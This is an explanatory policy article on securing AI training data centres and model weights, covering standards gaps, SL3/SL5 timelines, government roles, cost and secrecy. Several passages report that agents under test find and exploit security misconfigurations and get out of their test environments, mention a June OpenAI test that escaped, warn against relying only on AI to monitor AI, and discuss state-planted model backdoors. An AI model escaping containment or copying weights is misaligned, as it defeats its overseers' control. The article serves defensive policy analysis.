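In February the Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion. It examined where the assumptions behind widely used standards, including NIST's general catalogue, the international standard ISO 27001 and the audit scheme SOC 2, fail in a data centre that one company owns and uses only for training. It found that these standards work well in the environments they were designed for, which do not include AI training.

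Ordinary security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between chips, at speeds these tools may not be able to handle. Few companies supply the key hardware, so buyers also have little power to demand better security.

Training failures happen every day, and a company needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, to resume training afterwards. These copies are portable, which makes them a particular security problem. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't do enough to protect checkpoints, and recommends treating the systems that store them as highly privileged.

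It also recommends that the industry agree on names and response plans for incidents such as weight theft and sabotage of a training run. Without these, a security team might have to improvise while deciding whether to stop a cluster that is very expensive to leave idle.

Its main proposal is to add an AI overlay to NIST's strictest general set of controls. The SL5 Task Force published a draft in that format the following month. Until there is an accepted standard, companies have to treat a training cluster like any other data centre or invent their own controls.

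### Standards still in the works

NIST is developing more specific standards, and its *Securing AI Data Center* describes a workshop held in July 2026 as part of that work. The workshop programme lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND on an SL3 standard and one by Bennett Tomlinson on a wider framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. Neither the standard nor the framework seems to be public yet.

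The SL3 standard could be the more useful of the two in the short term. With an agreed list of requirements, an auditor could check whether Anthropic and OpenAI have reached SL3, which is now disputed.

Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force also presented AI705, an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres.

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance on the more urgent problem of models getting out of their test environments. It uses the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, "super intelligence", and what is apparently CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

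The agencies tell companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security settings. Where possible, agents should be able to reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. Companies should pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. They should also decide in advance how to respond to specific situations and automate those responses. An automated response might have stopped OpenAI's test in June.

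*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. METR president Chris Painter had told Congress earlier in October that companies did almost exactly that, because there is too much data for people to read. All ten recommended practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government.

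### Two plans for being ready in time

Facilities would still have to be built even after an SL5 standard was finished. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national programme, led by the White House, to create the same option.

| Step | Estimated time | Finished if work starts in January 2027 |
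|---|---|---|
| Government approval of a secure room | 12 to 18 months | January to July 2028 |
| Chips that resist tampering by states | 18 months to four years | July 2028 to January 2031 |
| Nevo's national programme | Two to three years | January 2029 to January 2030 |
| Switching a prepared site to SL5 | Six months | Depends on the decision |

The two plans are compatible. The Task Force tells a company what to build and buy early, while Nevo assigns government agencies the work that companies can't or won't do. For example, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, and the Commerce Department would map where AI hardware comes from.

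Both timetables look optimistic. Nevo wants a feasibility study first, then small pilot facilities, and full-scale construction only if the pilots succeed. These three stages seem unlikely to fit into three years. The six-month switch is realistic only if the building, shielding and suitable chips are already in place, so someone has to pay for them before anyone knows whether they are needed. A company could use the site as an ordinary data centre in the meantime, which would recover much of the cost.

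Anthropic considers it plausible that its models will be able to automate top-level research by early 2027. If they can, even the earliest dates in the table are too late, and the ordinary improvements that companies can make in a few months would matter more than SL5.

No American law described here requires a company to prepare for the security its future models will need. The EU Code comes closer, because signatories must describe the security they would need at each level of risk and estimate when their models will reach the next level. If a company expects a model to reach that level in one year but the necessary construction will take three, the AI Office can see the problem while there is still some time to act.

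### What a government can add

Nevo argues for government help partly because a company may not bear the harm of a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company loses nothing in peacetime, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Competition weakens the incentive further. When he wrote his proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

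Governments also have information, legal powers and technology that companies can't buy. Intelligence agencies may know which states are trying to steal a model and how. Nevo wants them to report regularly on such threats and speed up security clearances so that company staff can read the reports. He cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for changing employment law on vetting, the area where private checks are weakest. He also says the government has been reluctant to share some of its tamper-resistance technology, and wants it to release or license more.

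The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months as an exercise, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen staff credentials. No commercial tester can imitate a leading state this well. The agencies would have a conflict of interest, though. If an exercise reveals a secret flaw to a company, they may lose a tool for their own spying, so they might hold back their best methods.

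A cheaper option is to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that 16 sectors now have. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the designation to cover model weights, data centres and chips, with CISA in charge of cybersecurity. Companies could then get threat intelligence, security software and help after an attack, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the most capable models to get this status one day, but predicts that departments will fight over who leads.

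### Cost, secrecy and power

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is not out of proportion to what the industry spends on its biggest commercial sites. The government would own the facilities and companies would help to run them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

It is less clear why taxpayers should pay for this security. A company's indifference to harm that falls on others is a reason for the government to act, but the government could require the company to pay for its own security. If the rule applied to every American developer, none would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying. Public money is easier to justify for research that all developers can use and for pilots that show what works.

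Secrecy is harder to avoid. Some of it is necessary because publishing a plan of the defences would help an attacker. But if the methods are classified, outside researchers can't check them for mistakes, and an employee who reveals a problem could face prosecution as well as dismissal. Classified work would also exclude many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. Even New York's unclassified system exempts companies' incident reports from the state's public records law.

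The most serious objection to government-owned facilities is that they could give a small group of officials too much power. A model worth protecting at SL5 might find unknown flaws in well-defended systems or do the work of a whole research laboratory. If only vetted people could enter the facility, those officials could use the model for surveillance or cyberattacks, and few outsiders would know. Nevo explains who would guard and operate the facilities, but not who would decide what the models may do.

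Leaving security to the companies doesn't remove this danger, because a well-guarded private model gives a chief executive similar power. The government can also exert control without owning a data centre, as the Commerce Department showed in June with its licence rule for two Anthropic models.

Some kinds of help carry much less of this risk. An agency can warn a company about spies, vet the few people who handle weights and test the defences without gaining any right to use the model. Nevo says each of his recommendations would be worthwhile on its own, so a government could begin with these measures. Before the government builds a large facility of its own, Congress should settle who may use the models there and give an independent body enough access to check.
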